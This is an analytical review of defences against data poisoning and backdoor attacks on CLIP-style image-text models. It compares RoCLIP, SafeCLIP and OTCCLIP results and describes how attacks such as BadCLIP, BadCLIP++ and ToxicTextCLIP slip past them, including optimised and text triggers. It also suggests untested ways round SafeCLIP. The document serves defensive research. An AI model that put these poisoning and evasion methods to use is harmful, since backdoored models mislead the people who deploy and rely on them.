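Backdoor rates are far more precise, but only for the trigger and model tested. RoCLIP's main experiment used 300 triggered images, and zero successes among 300 put the upper limit on the success rate at 1%. All 300 images share one trigger, one attacker-chosen class and one trained model, so the limit applies only to new images carrying that trigger in that model. It is little evidence of whether the defence would stop a different backdoor.

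### What happens at high poison rates?

The RoCLIP paper has the best reported results for heavy poisoning. With K = 2, none of the targeted attacks succeeded at poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.05% or 0.5%, and 12.5% succeeded at 1%, or 10,000 planted captions. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at all four rates. The defence also roughly halved the model's zero-shot accuracy on some benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 34.9% to 17.0% on Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, and from 7.1% to 3.4% on Food-101.

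SafeCLIP seems to reach its limit sooner. When Yang and colleagues doubled the poisoning rate to 0.1%, one of the 16 targeted attacks succeeded on CC1M and none on COCO, while the patch backdoor still failed on both. At 0.5% they report only the patch backdoor, which failed on COCO, and the entry for CC1M is blank. As mentioned earlier, SafeCLIP's sorting mostly failed at this rate. The number of poisoned pairs may matter more than the rate, since 0.5% is 400 pairs in COCO but 5,000 in CC1M, easily enough to form a category of their own. Yang and colleagues say that a small set of pairs known to be clean would let SafeCLIP cope with much heavier poisoning, but they report no experiment that tests this.

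RoCLIP appears to withstand more poison than SafeCLIP, the newer method meant to improve on it. This is surprising but plausible, because RoCLIP re-pairs every image without having to decide which pairs are false, whereas SafeCLIP fails if its sorting fails. However, the only evidence that RoCLIP holds up at 0.5% comes from the paper that introduced it, and that result is hard to reconcile with the 56.25% reported in the OTCCLIP paper.

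OTCCLIP was probably tested at poisoning rates close to SafeCLIP's, rather than at the reported 0.5% for targeted poisoning and up to 5% for backdoors, which would give it the strongest record of all. In its experiments, the patch backdoor succeeded 31.0% of the time against an undefended model on COCO, exactly the figure in SafeCLIP's experiments, where 0.05% of the data was poisoned. At 5% there would have been about 4,000 poisoned pairs instead of 40, and the attack should have worked far more often. Three success rates against undefended models on CC1M also match SafeCLIP's exactly. And SafeCLIP stopped 15 of 16 targeted attacks on CC1M in OTCCLIP's tests, which would be surprising at a rate where its own developers say it can't sort the data. If the rates were close to SafeCLIP's, nobody has shown how OTCCLIP behaves under heavier poisoning.

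### What do the defences cost in accuracy?

All three papers measure accuracy on the same ten image benchmarks. The averages below come from their results for each benchmark.

| Whose experiment | Training | Dataset | Passes | Zero-shot, average | Zero-shot, ImageNet | Linear probe, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP's | Ordinary CLIP | CC1M | 24 | 10.4% | 9.6% | 48.8% |
| RoCLIP's | RoCLIP, K = 3 | CC1M | 24 | 9.3% | 6.6% | 54.7% |
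| SafeCLIP's | Ordinary CLIP | CC3M | 48 | 17.6% | 19.4% | 56.5% |
| SafeCLIP's | RoCLIP, K = 2 | CC3M | 24 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 48.2% |
| SafeCLIP's | SafeCLIP | CC3M | 48 | 18.6% | 18.2% | 57.0% |
| OTCCLIP's | SafeCLIP | CC1M | probably 48 | 11.7% | 9.9% | 51.3% |
| OTCCLIP's | OTCCLIP | CC1M | 32 | 13.1% | 10.5% | 56.7% |

With RoCLIP, linear-probe accuracy rose on nine of ten benchmarks, by as much as 12 percentage points, and by 5.9 points on average. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by almost a third. These figures come from the RoCLIP paper, but its written summary differs from them, claiming that the method improves linear-probe accuracy on all ten benchmarks, by up to 10%, and leaves zero-shot accuracy about the same.

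Yang and colleagues found that RoCLIP lowered accuracy by 9.7 points in zero-shot classification and 8.3 points in linear probes. The zero-shot loss was more than half of the undefended average, which was only 17.6%.

The two papers roughly agree on accuracy when K is the same. In the RoCLIP paper, linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 79.0% with K = 3 and 69.7% with K = 2. Yang and colleagues measured 67.1% with K = 2, on three times as much data. On CIFAR-100 the three figures are 57.8%, 46.6% and 45.9%. Part of the accuracy loss must come from training RoCLIP for half as many passes as the ordinary model, and much of the rest probably comes from K. In published results, RoCLIP has either kept fairly good accuracy under light poisoning or protected well against heavy poisoning, but no single setting has done both.

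The OTCCLIP paper obscures this trade-off. Its accuracy figures for ordinary CLIP and RoCLIP match those in the RoCLIP paper on every benchmark, so they presumably come from there. The RoCLIP figures are for the K = 3 model, which let through 12.5% of targeted attacks, but the OTCCLIP paper's two main tables together imply that a model with this accuracy let through 56.25%.

The most encouraging result is that SafeCLIP was about as accurate as ordinary CLIP, because both models trained for the stated 48 passes on the same 3 million image-caption pairs. SafeCLIP scored 0.9 points higher on average in zero-shot classification and 0.5 higher in linear probes. The zero-shot gain comes from a few benchmarks, mainly CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose from 48.2% to 54.7%. SafeCLIP lost 1.2 points on ImageNet and 1.9 on Food-101.

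The comparison on CC1M is weaker. SafeCLIP reached a zero-shot accuracy of 39.7% on CIFAR-10 after 48 passes and 43.1% after 64, against 34.9% for ordinary CLIP. But all six accuracy figures given for ordinary CLIP match those in the RoCLIP paper, where CLIP was trained for 24 passes. If the figures come from the same model, SafeCLIP had at least twice as much training.

OTCCLIP has the largest gains over ordinary CLIP, 2.8 points in zero-shot classification and 8.0 in linear probes. Its paper describes an improvement on all ten benchmarks, but zero-shot accuracy fell slightly on Food-101 and on a dataset of car models. OTCCLIP was trained for 32 passes over the data and the baseline for 24, so some of the gain may again come from extra training.

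All of these models perform poorly compared with OpenAI's best CLIP, which reached 76.2% on ImageNet. On five of the ten benchmarks (flowers, pets, cars, textures and aircraft), the models trained on CC1M scored between 0.5% and 5.5% in zero-shot classification, close to random guessing. A defence can hardly lower scores that are already this low, so these benchmarks pull the average differences towards zero and make every defence look less harmful to accuracy than it may be on a capable model.

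### How much of the gain is augmentation?

Most of the reported gains come from comparing a defended model trained on augmented data with an ordinary model trained without augmentation. In the RoCLIP paper's ablation on 100,000 pairs, adding the caption pool cancelled more than half of the linear-probe gain from augmentation. If the same holds for a million pairs, RoCLIP would score several points below ordinary CLIP trained with the same augmentation, despite its reported average gain of 5.9 points.

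SafeCLIP has this advantage and a second one, its single-modality loss, which, as Yang and colleagues mention, other researchers had already added to CLIP simply to make it more accurate. SafeCLIP's parity may therefore combine a drop in accuracy, from withholding the image-caption loss on most of the data, with a gain that a developer could get without the defence. The same may be true of OTCCLIP, which adds two alignment losses.

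None of the three papers compares its defended model's accuracy with that of an undefended model trained with the same augmentation on a million pairs or more. This baseline would need only one more training run per dataset. The accuracy lost to the defence itself, apart from any effect of the augmentation, is therefore known only for RoCLIP, and only on 100,000 pairs.

### Outside tests found much larger losses

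*TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a rival method of filtering out poisoned pairs, compared each defence with a matching undefended run. Across three attacks, RoCLIP lost 13 to 59 points of performance on clean data, SafeCLIP lost 51 to 77, and Semantic Shield lost none. RoCLIP and Semantic Shield did not reduce the success of targeted poisoning. SafeCLIP reduced it by 12.5 points, but raised the success of a patch-trigger attack by 75 points.

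Most of those attack results are multiples of 12.5 points, which suggests only eight test cases, so they are imprecise. The accuracy losses are too large to dismiss as imprecision. But a model that lost 77 points must have started above 77%, which is several times the zero-shot averages in the table above. Either the task was much easier than zero-shot classification over many classes, or the undefended model was much stronger than any in the three papers.

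A similar doubt applies to *BadCLIP++* (2026), which introduces a new backdoor attack. It reports that SafeCLIP removed most backdoors but that clean accuracy dropped to about 15–20%, and calls the result almost unusable. If that accuracy is for ImageNet, it is close to the 18.2% that Yang and colleagues reported for SafeCLIP, when their undefended model reached only 19.4%. SafeCLIP may have performed much as it did in its own paper, but looked worse because it was compared with an undefended model that had started from better weights or trained on more data.

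## What if a poisoned pair shows no mismatch?

In most of the attacks so far, the poisoned captions are plainly false, such as a caption about bananas on a street photo. In a label-consistent backdoor, an attacker can instead add the trigger to photos that do show bananas and keep their true captions. The mismatch assumption then fails, because the attacker has added only the trigger and the caption still matches the photo.

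Poisoned pairs with no mismatch work only for backdoor attacks. In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants the model to classify one particular cat photo as a plane, and any caption that helps achieve this must misdescribe the photo.

### Why the ordinary version does little harm

A label-consistent pair should pass all the defences' checks. SafeCLIP would measure a high similarity and treat the pair as safe. Semantic Shield would find the expected features and give the pair full weight. RoCLIP would retrieve another caption about bananas, which leaves any link between the trigger and bananas intact. But Yang and colleagues report that SafeCLIP stopped a label-consistent backdoor with an ordinary trigger. Sorting by mismatch can't explain this result, which is probably due to the attack itself and the augmentation.

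One reason is that learning the trigger would hardly reduce the loss. Once the model recognises bananas, it gives the caption a high probability without the trigger, so training pulls the picture and caption together only weakly. In an ordinary backdoor, the loss is large and the trigger is the only thing the poisoned pictures have in common, so learning it is the easiest way to reduce the loss.

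The trigger also needs a stronger effect at test time than in training, because the attacker will put it on a photo of a dog, where it must outweigh everything that identifies the dog. The model has never trained on such a picture. Random cropping weakens the trigger further.

These weaknesses come from using an arbitrary mark. If the encoder already represents the trigger as slightly banana-like, the model needs to learn much less.

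### A trigger that resembles the target class

*BadCLIP* (Liang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a trigger of this kind. Using OpenAI's released CLIP model, the researchers adjusted a small patch until pictures carrying it had vectors close to those of banana captions and real banana photos. Most of these pictures show something other than bananas, so a person would still see that the captions are false. But the defences rely on the encoder's vectors, where the mismatch is much smaller.

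Researchers poisoned 1,500 of 500,000 pairs from CC3M (0.3%) and trained OpenAI's model on the data for 10 more passes. The optimised patch then succeeded 98.81% of the time, hardly better than an ordinary patch at 96.34%. But after they fine-tuned the model with CleanCLIP on clean pairs to repair it, the optimised patch still worked 89.60% of the time, compared with 17.13% for the ordinary one.

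The difference is even larger with a linear probe, where the ordinary patch succeeds 0.18% of the time and BadCLIP 99.14%. This suggests why a backdoor can work in zero-shot classification but not in a linear probe, a question Carlini and Terzis left open. An ordinary trigger may gather pictures into a cluster of their own, which training links to the attacker's captions. A linear classifier is trained on clean photos, so none of its examples would link that cluster to bananas. BadCLIP's trigger instead moves pictures close to those of real bananas, which the classifier has learned to label.

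Liang and colleagues did not test RoCLIP, SafeCLIP or any other defence designed for CLIP pretraining. Their closest test adapted Anti-Backdoor Learning, using a clean CLIP model to score every pair by the similarity of its image and caption. BadCLIP's poisoned pairs scored closer to clean pairs than those of two other attacks did. After they discarded 2,000 suspicious pairs and trained on the rest, BadCLIP still succeeded 89.03% of the time and the ordinary patch 70.01%, so this filter worked poorly even when the mismatch was obvious.

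### Making the caption partly true

The successor attack in *BadCLIP++* also hides the mismatch in the text. It inserts a phrase about the target class into the original caption, so most of the caption still describes the picture. The trigger looks like a QR code, which is common in real photos.

This disguise weakens the attack. Changing only BadCLIP's captions in this way cut its success rate from 98.81% to 63.22% without a defence, and from 89.60% to 23.95% after CleanCLIP. A better trigger and a more careful choice of pairs raised these figures to 98.92% and 81.13%. The paper's headline result of 99.98% after CleanCLIP also needs extra loss terms, which an attacker can add only by controlling the training, and the defences covered here aren't claimed to stop an attacker with that control.

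*BadCLIP++* includes a proof of why clean training may fail to remove such a backdoor. Let $u$ be the vector from the average of the other classes' images to the average of the target class, with length $m$. Let $\Delta$ be the vector from the target-class average to the average of the triggered images, with length at most $\varepsilon$. In simplified form, clean pairs pull in the direction $u$ and poisoned pairs in the direction $u+\Delta$, and

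$$\langle u,\,u+\Delta\rangle = m^2+\langle u,\Delta\rangle \;\ge\; m(m-\varepsilon)$$

The two pulls therefore don't oppose each other as long as $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $m$. The condition is stricter for the network's parameters, where $m$ must exceed $\varepsilon$ times a factor that depends on how the parameters affect the vectors.

RoCLIP's explanation of why poisoned pairs lag depends on clean pairs doing little to help them. A trigger close to the target class could remove this disadvantage, but the measured effect is small. The cosine between the clean and poisoned gradients averaged 0.035 and was positive in 75% of batches, compared with 42% for BadCLIP. On average, the gradients were nearly at right angles, so clean training seems to leave the backdoor mostly unchanged rather than strengthen it.

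### RoCLIP and SafeCLIP against BadCLIP++

The *BadCLIP++* experiments include RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and UBT, a method that uses similarity to find suspicious pairs and then makes the model unlearn them. The first row below gives accuracy on ordinary images without an attack, and the others give attack success rates.

| | No defence | UBT | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 59.69% | 59.12% | 58.32% | 20.94% |
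| Ordinary patch | 97.00% | 0.00% | 91.06% | 0.11% |
| BadCLIP | 98.81% | 0.02% | 90.13% | 0.12% |
| BadCLIP++ | 99.99% | 98.67% | 97.05% | 0.37% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences, which these figures contradict.

RoCLIP failed even against the ordinary patch, so its failure against BadCLIP++ is little evidence about the mismatch assumption. The test conditions were also far from those RoCLIP was designed for. The experiments seem to have further trained OpenAI's model for 10 passes at a very low learning rate, with 0.3% of the data poisoned. Yang and colleagues trained from scratch and, in their main backdoor experiment, used a twentieth of that poison rate.

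SafeCLIP stopped every attack, but this doesn't show that it recognised the poisoned pairs. The undefended model was OpenAI's, which explains why SafeCLIP's accuracy looked so much worse here than in its own paper. If SafeCLIP started from the same weights, as it appears to have, it destroyed about two thirds of the model's original accuracy, even on clean data. Training that did so much damage may also have weakened the trigger's effect, especially if the trigger was optimised for the original weights.

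UBT provides better evidence that hiding the mismatch matters. It almost completely removed the ordinary patch attack and BadCLIP, which both replace the caption, but had almost no effect on BadCLIP++, which keeps most of the original caption. BadCLIP++ differs in other ways too, so the caption may not fully explain the result.

Even BadCLIP++'s poisoned pairs show some mismatch. VDC, a filter that uses a multimodal language model to check whether an image and its caption agree, flagged 58% of them and 29% of the clean pairs. It flagged 89% of the pairs poisoned with the ordinary patch.

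### Would such a trigger work from scratch?

Neither paper trains CLIP from scratch, the setting that matters most for pretraining defences. Liang and colleagues optimised their trigger against an encoder that was already trained. At the start of pretraining the encoders are random, so they can't represent any mark as banana-like. The trigger would have to become banana-like as the model learns, preferably before the defence first checks the pairs.

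There is some evidence that the resemblance carries over between encoders. In *BadCLIP++*, poisoned data made with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP also worked on a CLIP model with a different type of image encoder. In a linear probe, the BadCLIP++ attack succeeded 98.74% of the time, compared with 89.26% for BadCLIP and 0.05% for the ordinary patch. However, that model was also fully trained before it was exposed to the poison, and OpenAI had trained both models on the same 400 million pairs. An encoder that has just finished SafeCLIP's warm-up on a million pairs may represent the trigger quite differently.

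If the resemblance did develop early enough, RoCLIP might retrieve a banana caption for a triggered street photo, and training would then strengthen the backdoor even in the re-pairing passes meant to weaken it. SafeCLIP would rank the pair highly and admit it to the safe set. Semantic Shield's attention loss ignores parts of the image that match none of the expected features, but a banana-like patch might match one. OTCCLIP could cope better with a small trigger because its matching gives every image patch equal weight, so one or two patches can't dominate, though nobody has tested this.

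### Poisoning without captions

Image-only contrastive learning uses no captions, so there is no image-caption mismatch to detect. The usual loss trains an encoder to produce similar vectors for two augmented copies of each image, and developers later train a classifier on the encoder's vectors.

*PoisonedEncoder* (2022) carries out targeted poisoning in this setting. Each poisoned image combines the photo the attacker wants misclassified with a picture from the attacker's chosen class. Random cropping may produce one copy that shows mainly the target photo and another that shows mainly the chosen class, and the loss pulls the two together. The attack therefore depends on cropping, which helps the defender in RoCLIP by cutting off triggers.

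The paper tests three defences that change the training:

- Early stopping ends training before the encoder has fully learned the poison, but the encoder also learns less from clean images.
- Bagging trains several encoders on random subsets of the data and combines their predictions, so that few poisoned images influence each one. The cost is that each encoder has less data to learn from.
- Training without random cropping removes the step that brings the two pictures together, but image-only learning relies heavily on cropping to learn useful features.

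*PoisonedEncoder* also tests one defence applied before training and one applied after it. The paper reports that its defences reduced the attack's success, but all of them either made the encoder less useful or required a large set of clean images.

Backdoors with fixed triggers are weaker in this setting. In *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that augmentation damages the trigger, and that the loss, by pushing different images apart, also makes it harder to tie the trigger closely to the target class. They therefore optimised the trigger by alternating between training a stand-in encoder on poisoned data, to simulate the victim's training, and adjusting the trigger so that the encoder keeps images carrying it close to the target class. The resulting change to an image is faint, at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels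 per pixel.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded with 1% of the training images poisoned. Each range covers three image-only training methods, two of which differ from the one used to train the stand-in encoder. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0–10.4% | 1.0–1.1% |
| Fixed patch | 12.9–20.8% | 6.2–13.9% |
| Fixed frequency pattern | 23.9–34.8% | 35.6–46.6% |
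| Optimised trigger | 84.6–94.8% | 96.5–99.8% |

The optimised trigger works far better than the others, but 1% is a high poisoning rate. In a dataset with 100 equal classes, 1% of the images is the size of a whole class. On CIFAR-10 it is a tenth of a class, so the CIFAR-10 result is more informative. The fixed patterns may also be stronger than they appear here.

### Can training speed reveal the poison?

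In image-only learning, the poisoned images often come from the target class itself and carry no false label. *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) argues that the model then learns the class and the trigger together. A supervised classifier can learn the trigger from the poisoned images and the class from the clean ones, more or less independently. In contrastive learning, if the target class is bananas, the loss matches two copies of a photo that contains both bananas and the trigger, so what the encoder learns about the bananas affects what it learns about the trigger, and vice versa.

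They trained supervised and contrastive models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, again with 1% of the images poisoned. In the supervised models, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, in some cases to almost zero within a few passes through the data. In the contrastive models, the two losses fell at about the same rate. When the images were plotted by their vectors, the poisoned ones formed separate clusters in the supervised models but overlapped with clean images of the target class in the contrastive models. With a frequency-based trigger, the contrastive attack succeeded between 61.5% and 98.3% of the time on CIFAR-10, well above what Sun and colleagues found for a fixed trigger of the same general kind.

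The loss curves are weaker evidence for joint learning than they seem. The image-only loss measures whether two copies of the same picture match, not whether the model assigns the attacker's class, as a supervised loss does. It can therefore fall even if the model hasn't linked the trigger to anything. The curves show that a defender can't find the poison by watching this loss, but they don't show that the model learns the trigger and the class at the same speed. The overlapping clusters are better evidence for Li and colleagues' argument.

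CLIP lies somewhere between these two cases, because a caption works much like a label. If a backdoor uses false captions, the model can learn the trigger from the poisoned pairs alone, as in a supervised attack. That would fit the finding in *CleanCLIP* that similarity rises faster for backdoored pairs than for clean ones. In a label-consistent backdoor, the poisoned pictures contain both the class and the trigger, so I expect the similarity of the poisoned pairs to rise about as fast as that of clean pairs. Defences that look for poor matches or unusually fast learning would then have no signal to use.

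### Could the risky set teach SafeCLIP a backdoor?

SafeCLIP keeps false captions away from risky images by training on those images without their captions. Attacks that work without captions suggest a way around this. The image-only loss could place images with the trigger near banana photos, while the safe pairs link banana photos with banana captions. A dog photo with the trigger would then be close to the banana captions, although no pair connected them directly.

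The risky set initially holds most of the data, so it could contain most label-consistent pairs even if none looked suspicious. The warm-up also applies the image-only loss to every image.

SafeCLIP's version of this loss, which matches each image with a similar one, might help or hurt. For a banana photo with a trigger, the similar image is probably a banana photo without one. Pulling the two together could teach the encoder to ignore the trigger or to treat it as another sign of bananas. An ordinary trigger probably does little damage this way, since the fixed patch in Sun and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 succeeded only slightly more often than chance, even at a poison rate of 1%. A trigger optimised for image-only training is more worrying.

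The poison rate in those experiments is twenty times the 0.05% in SafeCLIP's main tests, but an attacker may not need such a high rate. The attack's success could depend instead on the trigger's share of the target class, which was a tenth on CIFAR-10. If bananas appear in 1,000 of a million web images, a tenth of them is 100 images, or 0.01% of the dataset. Training SafeCLIP from scratch with such a trigger, at several poison rates, would show whether the image-only loss protects the model or gives the attacker another way to poison it.

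## Do the defences hold against stronger attacks and attackers who know them?

An attack can be strong without being adaptive. A strong attack does more damage to an undefended model than earlier attacks did, for instance because the model learns the false link faster from its captions. An adaptive attack uses knowledge of a particular defence to get past it. A defence that stops a strong attack might therefore still fail against an attacker who knows how it works. If a strong attack succeeds without being adaptive, the defence can be beaten even by attackers who don't know about it.

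The RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers both assume an attacker who knows the training algorithm and its settings, which should include the defence. But the attacks in their main experiments do not use this knowledge. They are attacks that researchers had already used on ordinary CLIP.

### Better captions

*ToxicTextCLIP* introduces a strong attack whose attacker knows nothing about the model's structure or training method. The attack uses captions in which every detail, including the background, fits the attacker's class, so that the model learns the same false link from all of them. The captions are plausible text about that class, but they don't describe the image.

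The experiments used two ResNet-50 models, each trained for 10 passes, one on a million pairs from CC3M and the other on a million from YFCC. The attack targeted 24 photos with 35 poisoned pairs each. RoCLIP's main experiment used about as much poison (16 photos with 50 pairs each), so any extra strength in this attack has to come from the captions. The baseline is mmPoison, an older attack that uses ordinary captions about the attacker's class.

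| Dataset | Attack | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | mmPoison | 62.50% | 33.33% | 25.00% |
| CC3M | ToxicTextCLIP | 95.83% | 70.83% | 64.17% |
| YFCC | mmPoison | 66.67% | 50.00% | 16.67% |
| YFCC | ToxicTextCLIP | 91.67% | 75.00% | 54.17% |

The printed figure of 64.17% can't be right, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of photos out of 24. It could be a misprint for 54.17%, which is 13 photos, or for 66.67%, which is 16. Either way, more than half of the attacks succeeded against SafeCLIP.

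The better captions help the attacker about as much against RoCLIP as against no defence. On CC3M they add eight successful attacks against the undefended model and nine against RoCLIP, and on YFCC they add six with or without RoCLIP. So the attack seems to be stronger in general rather than better at evading RoCLIP specifically, and RoCLIP stops only some of the attempts.

The mmPoison results are just as important, because mmPoison resembles the attacks in the defences' own papers. Against RoCLIP it succeeded on 8 of 24 photos, which is compatible with the 2 of 16 in RoCLIP's main experiment. Against SafeCLIP it succeeded on 6 of 24, compared with none of 16 in SafeCLIP's own test on a million pairs. If SafeCLIP were equally good in both experiments, all six successes would fall among the 24 photos only about 4% of the time. The new experiment's conditions were therefore probably harder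 for SafeCLIP, even before the captions improved.

### Were ten passes too few?

SafeCLIP's developers trained for 48 passes after the warm-up, so the 10 passes in *ToxicTextCLIP* may be too few for a fair test. *ToxicTextCLIP* doesn't say whether the 10 include the six warm-up passes. If they do, only four were left for the main training.

However, a short run should mostly help SafeCLIP. The safe set starts at about 11% of a million pairs and grows by one percentage point per pass, so it holds about a fifth of the data after 10 passes and almost 60% after 48. In a short run, fewer pairs get the image-caption loss, and the model trains on each of them fewer times.

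The learning rate is a more serious problem. The *ToxicTextCLIP* experiments used 0.00005, a tenth of SafeCLIP's usual rate. SafeCLIP's sorting depends on a single pass, at a hundredth of the usual rate, to connect the two encoders. If the experiments kept that ratio, the pass may have been too weak to connect the encoders, and the sorting would then have been close to chance.

A rough calculation fits this explanation. If SafeCLIP sorted pairs no better than chance, it would apply the image-caption loss to each target's 35 poisoned pairs about 56 times in total over 10 passes. In the undefended model, half of the attacks had succeeded by the second pass, after about 70 exposures per target. A success rate of over 50% is therefore roughly what we would expect if SafeCLIP's sorting had failed. *ToxicTextCLIP* doesn't report how many poisoned pairs were in the safe set or how accurate the defended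 models were. Either figure would help show whether SafeCLIP was working as intended.

Short training does little to explain RoCLIP's failure, because RoCLIP becomes easier to poison as training goes on. A bigger problem is that the attack succeeds early. With the standard setting, RoCLIP first re-pairs images in the third pass, and by then half of the attacks on an undefended model have already worked. Augmentation should slow the attack during the first two passes, but evidently not enough.

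### Triggers in the text

*ToxicTextCLIP* also puts backdoor triggers in captions instead of images. Each poisoned pair combines a real photo of a boat with a caption that describes something else and contains the trigger. If the attack works, adding the trigger to any search phrase makes the model return pictures of boats. One version uses a rare word as the trigger, with 100 poisoned pairs in a million, and another uses an ordinary sentence.

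The table shows how often a boat came first in the search results for models trained on CC3M. Without an attack, this happened 0.38% of the time.

| Trigger | Captions | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Random | 72.13% | 37.85% | 13.63% |
| Word | ToxicTextCLIP | 92.66% | 48.21% | 29.72% |
| Sentence | Random | 64.41% | 57.82% | 20.17% |
| Sentence | ToxicTextCLIP | 98.68% | 91.15% | 60.96% |

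RoCLIP barely weakens the sentence trigger. This makes sense, because re-pairing finds a new caption for each image but never a new image for a caption. The error here is in how the model represents the trigger, not the boat photo, and the triggered caption drops out of the loss for that pass. RoCLIP's pool could even strengthen the trigger, because it also collects triggered captions, and once these lie close to boats, clean boat photos may retrieve them.

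Augmentation also helps less, because cropping can remove a mark from an image but doesn't change the caption. RoCLIP also swaps, replaces and deletes words, which can remove a one-word trigger, but a sentence is still recognisable after losing a word or two. That may be why the sentence trigger survived RoCLIP much better.

SafeCLIP's sorting should still apply, since most of the caption describes something other than a boat. SafeCLIP reduced the effect of both triggers more than RoCLIP did, though the sentence trigger still worked most of the time. The doubts about the learning rate apply here too.

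Checking only the text instead can miss most poisoned captions. *ToxicTextCLIP* tested ONION, a filter that looks for words that don't fit their sentence, and found that it caught only about 3.2% of the captions with the sentence trigger. The generated captions were also more fluent than the web captions they came from, as measured by how well a language model could predict them.

A text trigger is a narrower threat than an image trigger. In zero-shot classification, the developer writes the captions, so the attacker cannot add a trigger. The attack matters where other people supply the text, as in image search.

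### Other independent tests

Huang and colleagues tested RoCLIP and SafeCLIP on their 2.3 million pairs from CC3M. They trained for 30 passes in their general setup and followed SafeCLIP's published warm-up, so the objections to *ToxicTextCLIP* apply much less here. They also measured SafeCLIP's sorting separately. The last column gives the probability that a random poisoned pair looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is no better than chance.

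| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | SafeCLIP's sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 100% | 0.1% | 0% | 83% |
| Patch, true captions | 0.07% | 95.0% | 0% | 19.9% | 47% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 0.1% | 83.8% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 86% |
| Photo filter | 0.1% | 78.7% | 14.6% | 54.5% | 46% |
| Blended (faint picture) | 0.1% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 53.6% | 57% |
| Three triggers, one class | 0.1% | 79.5% | 2.0% | 32.6% | 81% |
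| Three triggers, several classes | 0.1% | 74.7% | 13.9% | 30.9% | 78% |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.01% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |

None of these attacks is adaptive, and most are old. Both defences stop the visible patch trigger that their own papers use most, but they do much worse against some triggers that cover the whole image. Yang and colleagues reported that a Blended trigger succeeded 0.3% of the time against SafeCLIP on CC3M, at a higher poison rate than here. The two experiments probably blended in different patterns. If so, a good result against one pattern may not carry over to another.

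SafeCLIP's failures don't seem to come from a badly trained model. Its zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was about 17%, the same as an undefended model's, which supports its developers' claim that it reduces accuracy only slightly. RoCLIP's accuracy fell to between 12% and 13% in most runs. Huang and colleagues describe RoCLIP as using a single-modality loss, which the published method doesn't have, so they may have tested a different version.

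The sorting scores help explain SafeCLIP's results. The photo filter and the Blended trigger both have scores near 50%, and both still work more than half of the time. Sorting did even worse against the photo filter on two other datasets, with scores of 26% on CC12M, a larger relative of CC3M, and 6% on RedCaps, a collection of captioned images. A score of 6% means that the poisoned pairs nearly always looked safer than the clean ones.

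Scores this low contradict the premise that the model can detect a mismatch before it learns the poison. A likely explanation is that a filter over the whole image is easy to learn. The single-modality warm-up may group the filtered images together, and one image-caption pass may then be enough to link that group to the attacker's captions.

Growing the safe set probably does more harm. To catch 95% of the poisoned pairs on CC3M, SafeCLIP would have to reject 84% of the clean pairs against the photo-filter attack and 74% against the Blended trigger. It is about that strict at first, because the safe set starts with only 18% of the data. After 30 passes at the published rate of growth, the set would hold almost half the data, and far more poisoned pairs could get in.

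The patch attack with true captions tests the assumption that poisoned images and captions don't match. As expected, SafeCLIP's sorting can't recognise these pairs, but SafeCLIP still reduced the attack's success from 95% to 19.9%, and RoCLIP reduced it to zero. Augmentation probably accounts for most of the protection. The 95% success rate without a defence also shows that an ordinary patch can be a serious threat even when every caption is true.

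The targeted result, which looks like the worst failure, seems to rest on one photo with about 230 poisoned copies, so it shows that both defences can fail but not how often. In the small test in *TraceGuard*, the defences also did little against targeted poisoning. No independent test of OTCCLIP seems to have appeared.

### The adaptive tests by the defences' developers

The developers of RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and OTCCLIP did consider attackers who know the defence. Only OTCCLIP's test optimises the attack against the defence itself.

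| Defence | Attack | Optimised against the defence? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCLIP | False class that looks like the true one | No | Experiment with eight pairs of classes |
| SafeCLIP | Trigger on images with true captions | No | Experiment, 0% success |
| SafeCLIP | Images that blend two pictures | No | Argument only |
| SafeCLIP | Several triggers at once | No | Experiment, 0% success |
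| OTCCLIP | Trigger that lowers the matching cost | Yes | Experiment, 0% success |

Yang and colleagues tested RoCLIP on pairs of similar classes, such as cats and dogs or hammers and screwdrivers, and report that the defence still worked. Similar classes are a sensible choice because RoCLIP might retrieve a dog caption for a cat photo and so strengthen the poison itself. But the attacker only picks an easier class and does nothing to influence which caption RoCLIP retrieves. The test is also small. If it used one photo for each of the eight pairs, even a perfect result would rule out only failure rates above 31%, with 95% confidence.

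SafeCLIP's main adaptive test checks whether image-only training will learn a trigger from correctly captioned images. Yang and colleagues ran it on a million pairs, poisoning up to 0.15% of them. After the warm-up, 94.5% of the triggered images were in the risky set, and the attack never succeeded in a linear probe.

The risky set held about 89% of all the data, so random sorting would have put about 89% of the triggered images there, not far below the 94.5% the defence achieved. Putting images in the risky set also doesn't protect against an attack on the image-only loss. Yang and colleagues say that augmentation and pairing each image with a similar one help too, but the 0% success rate doesn't show whether they do, because the test used an ordinary trigger and had no reported undefended model for comparison. An optimised trigger like that of Sun and colleagues would be a much better test.

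Yang and colleagues argue that an attack using blended images would fail, but they did not test it. In this attack, which comes from semi-supervised learning, the attacker plants a series of pictures that change gradually from the target photo into a picture of the chosen class. They argue that pictures near the chosen class are harmless, and that those near the target photo have visibly false captions, so SafeCLIP will treat them as risky. This argument does not cover the middle of the series, where each caption is partly true. Those pictures need to be tested because the attack relies on small steps between the two ends.

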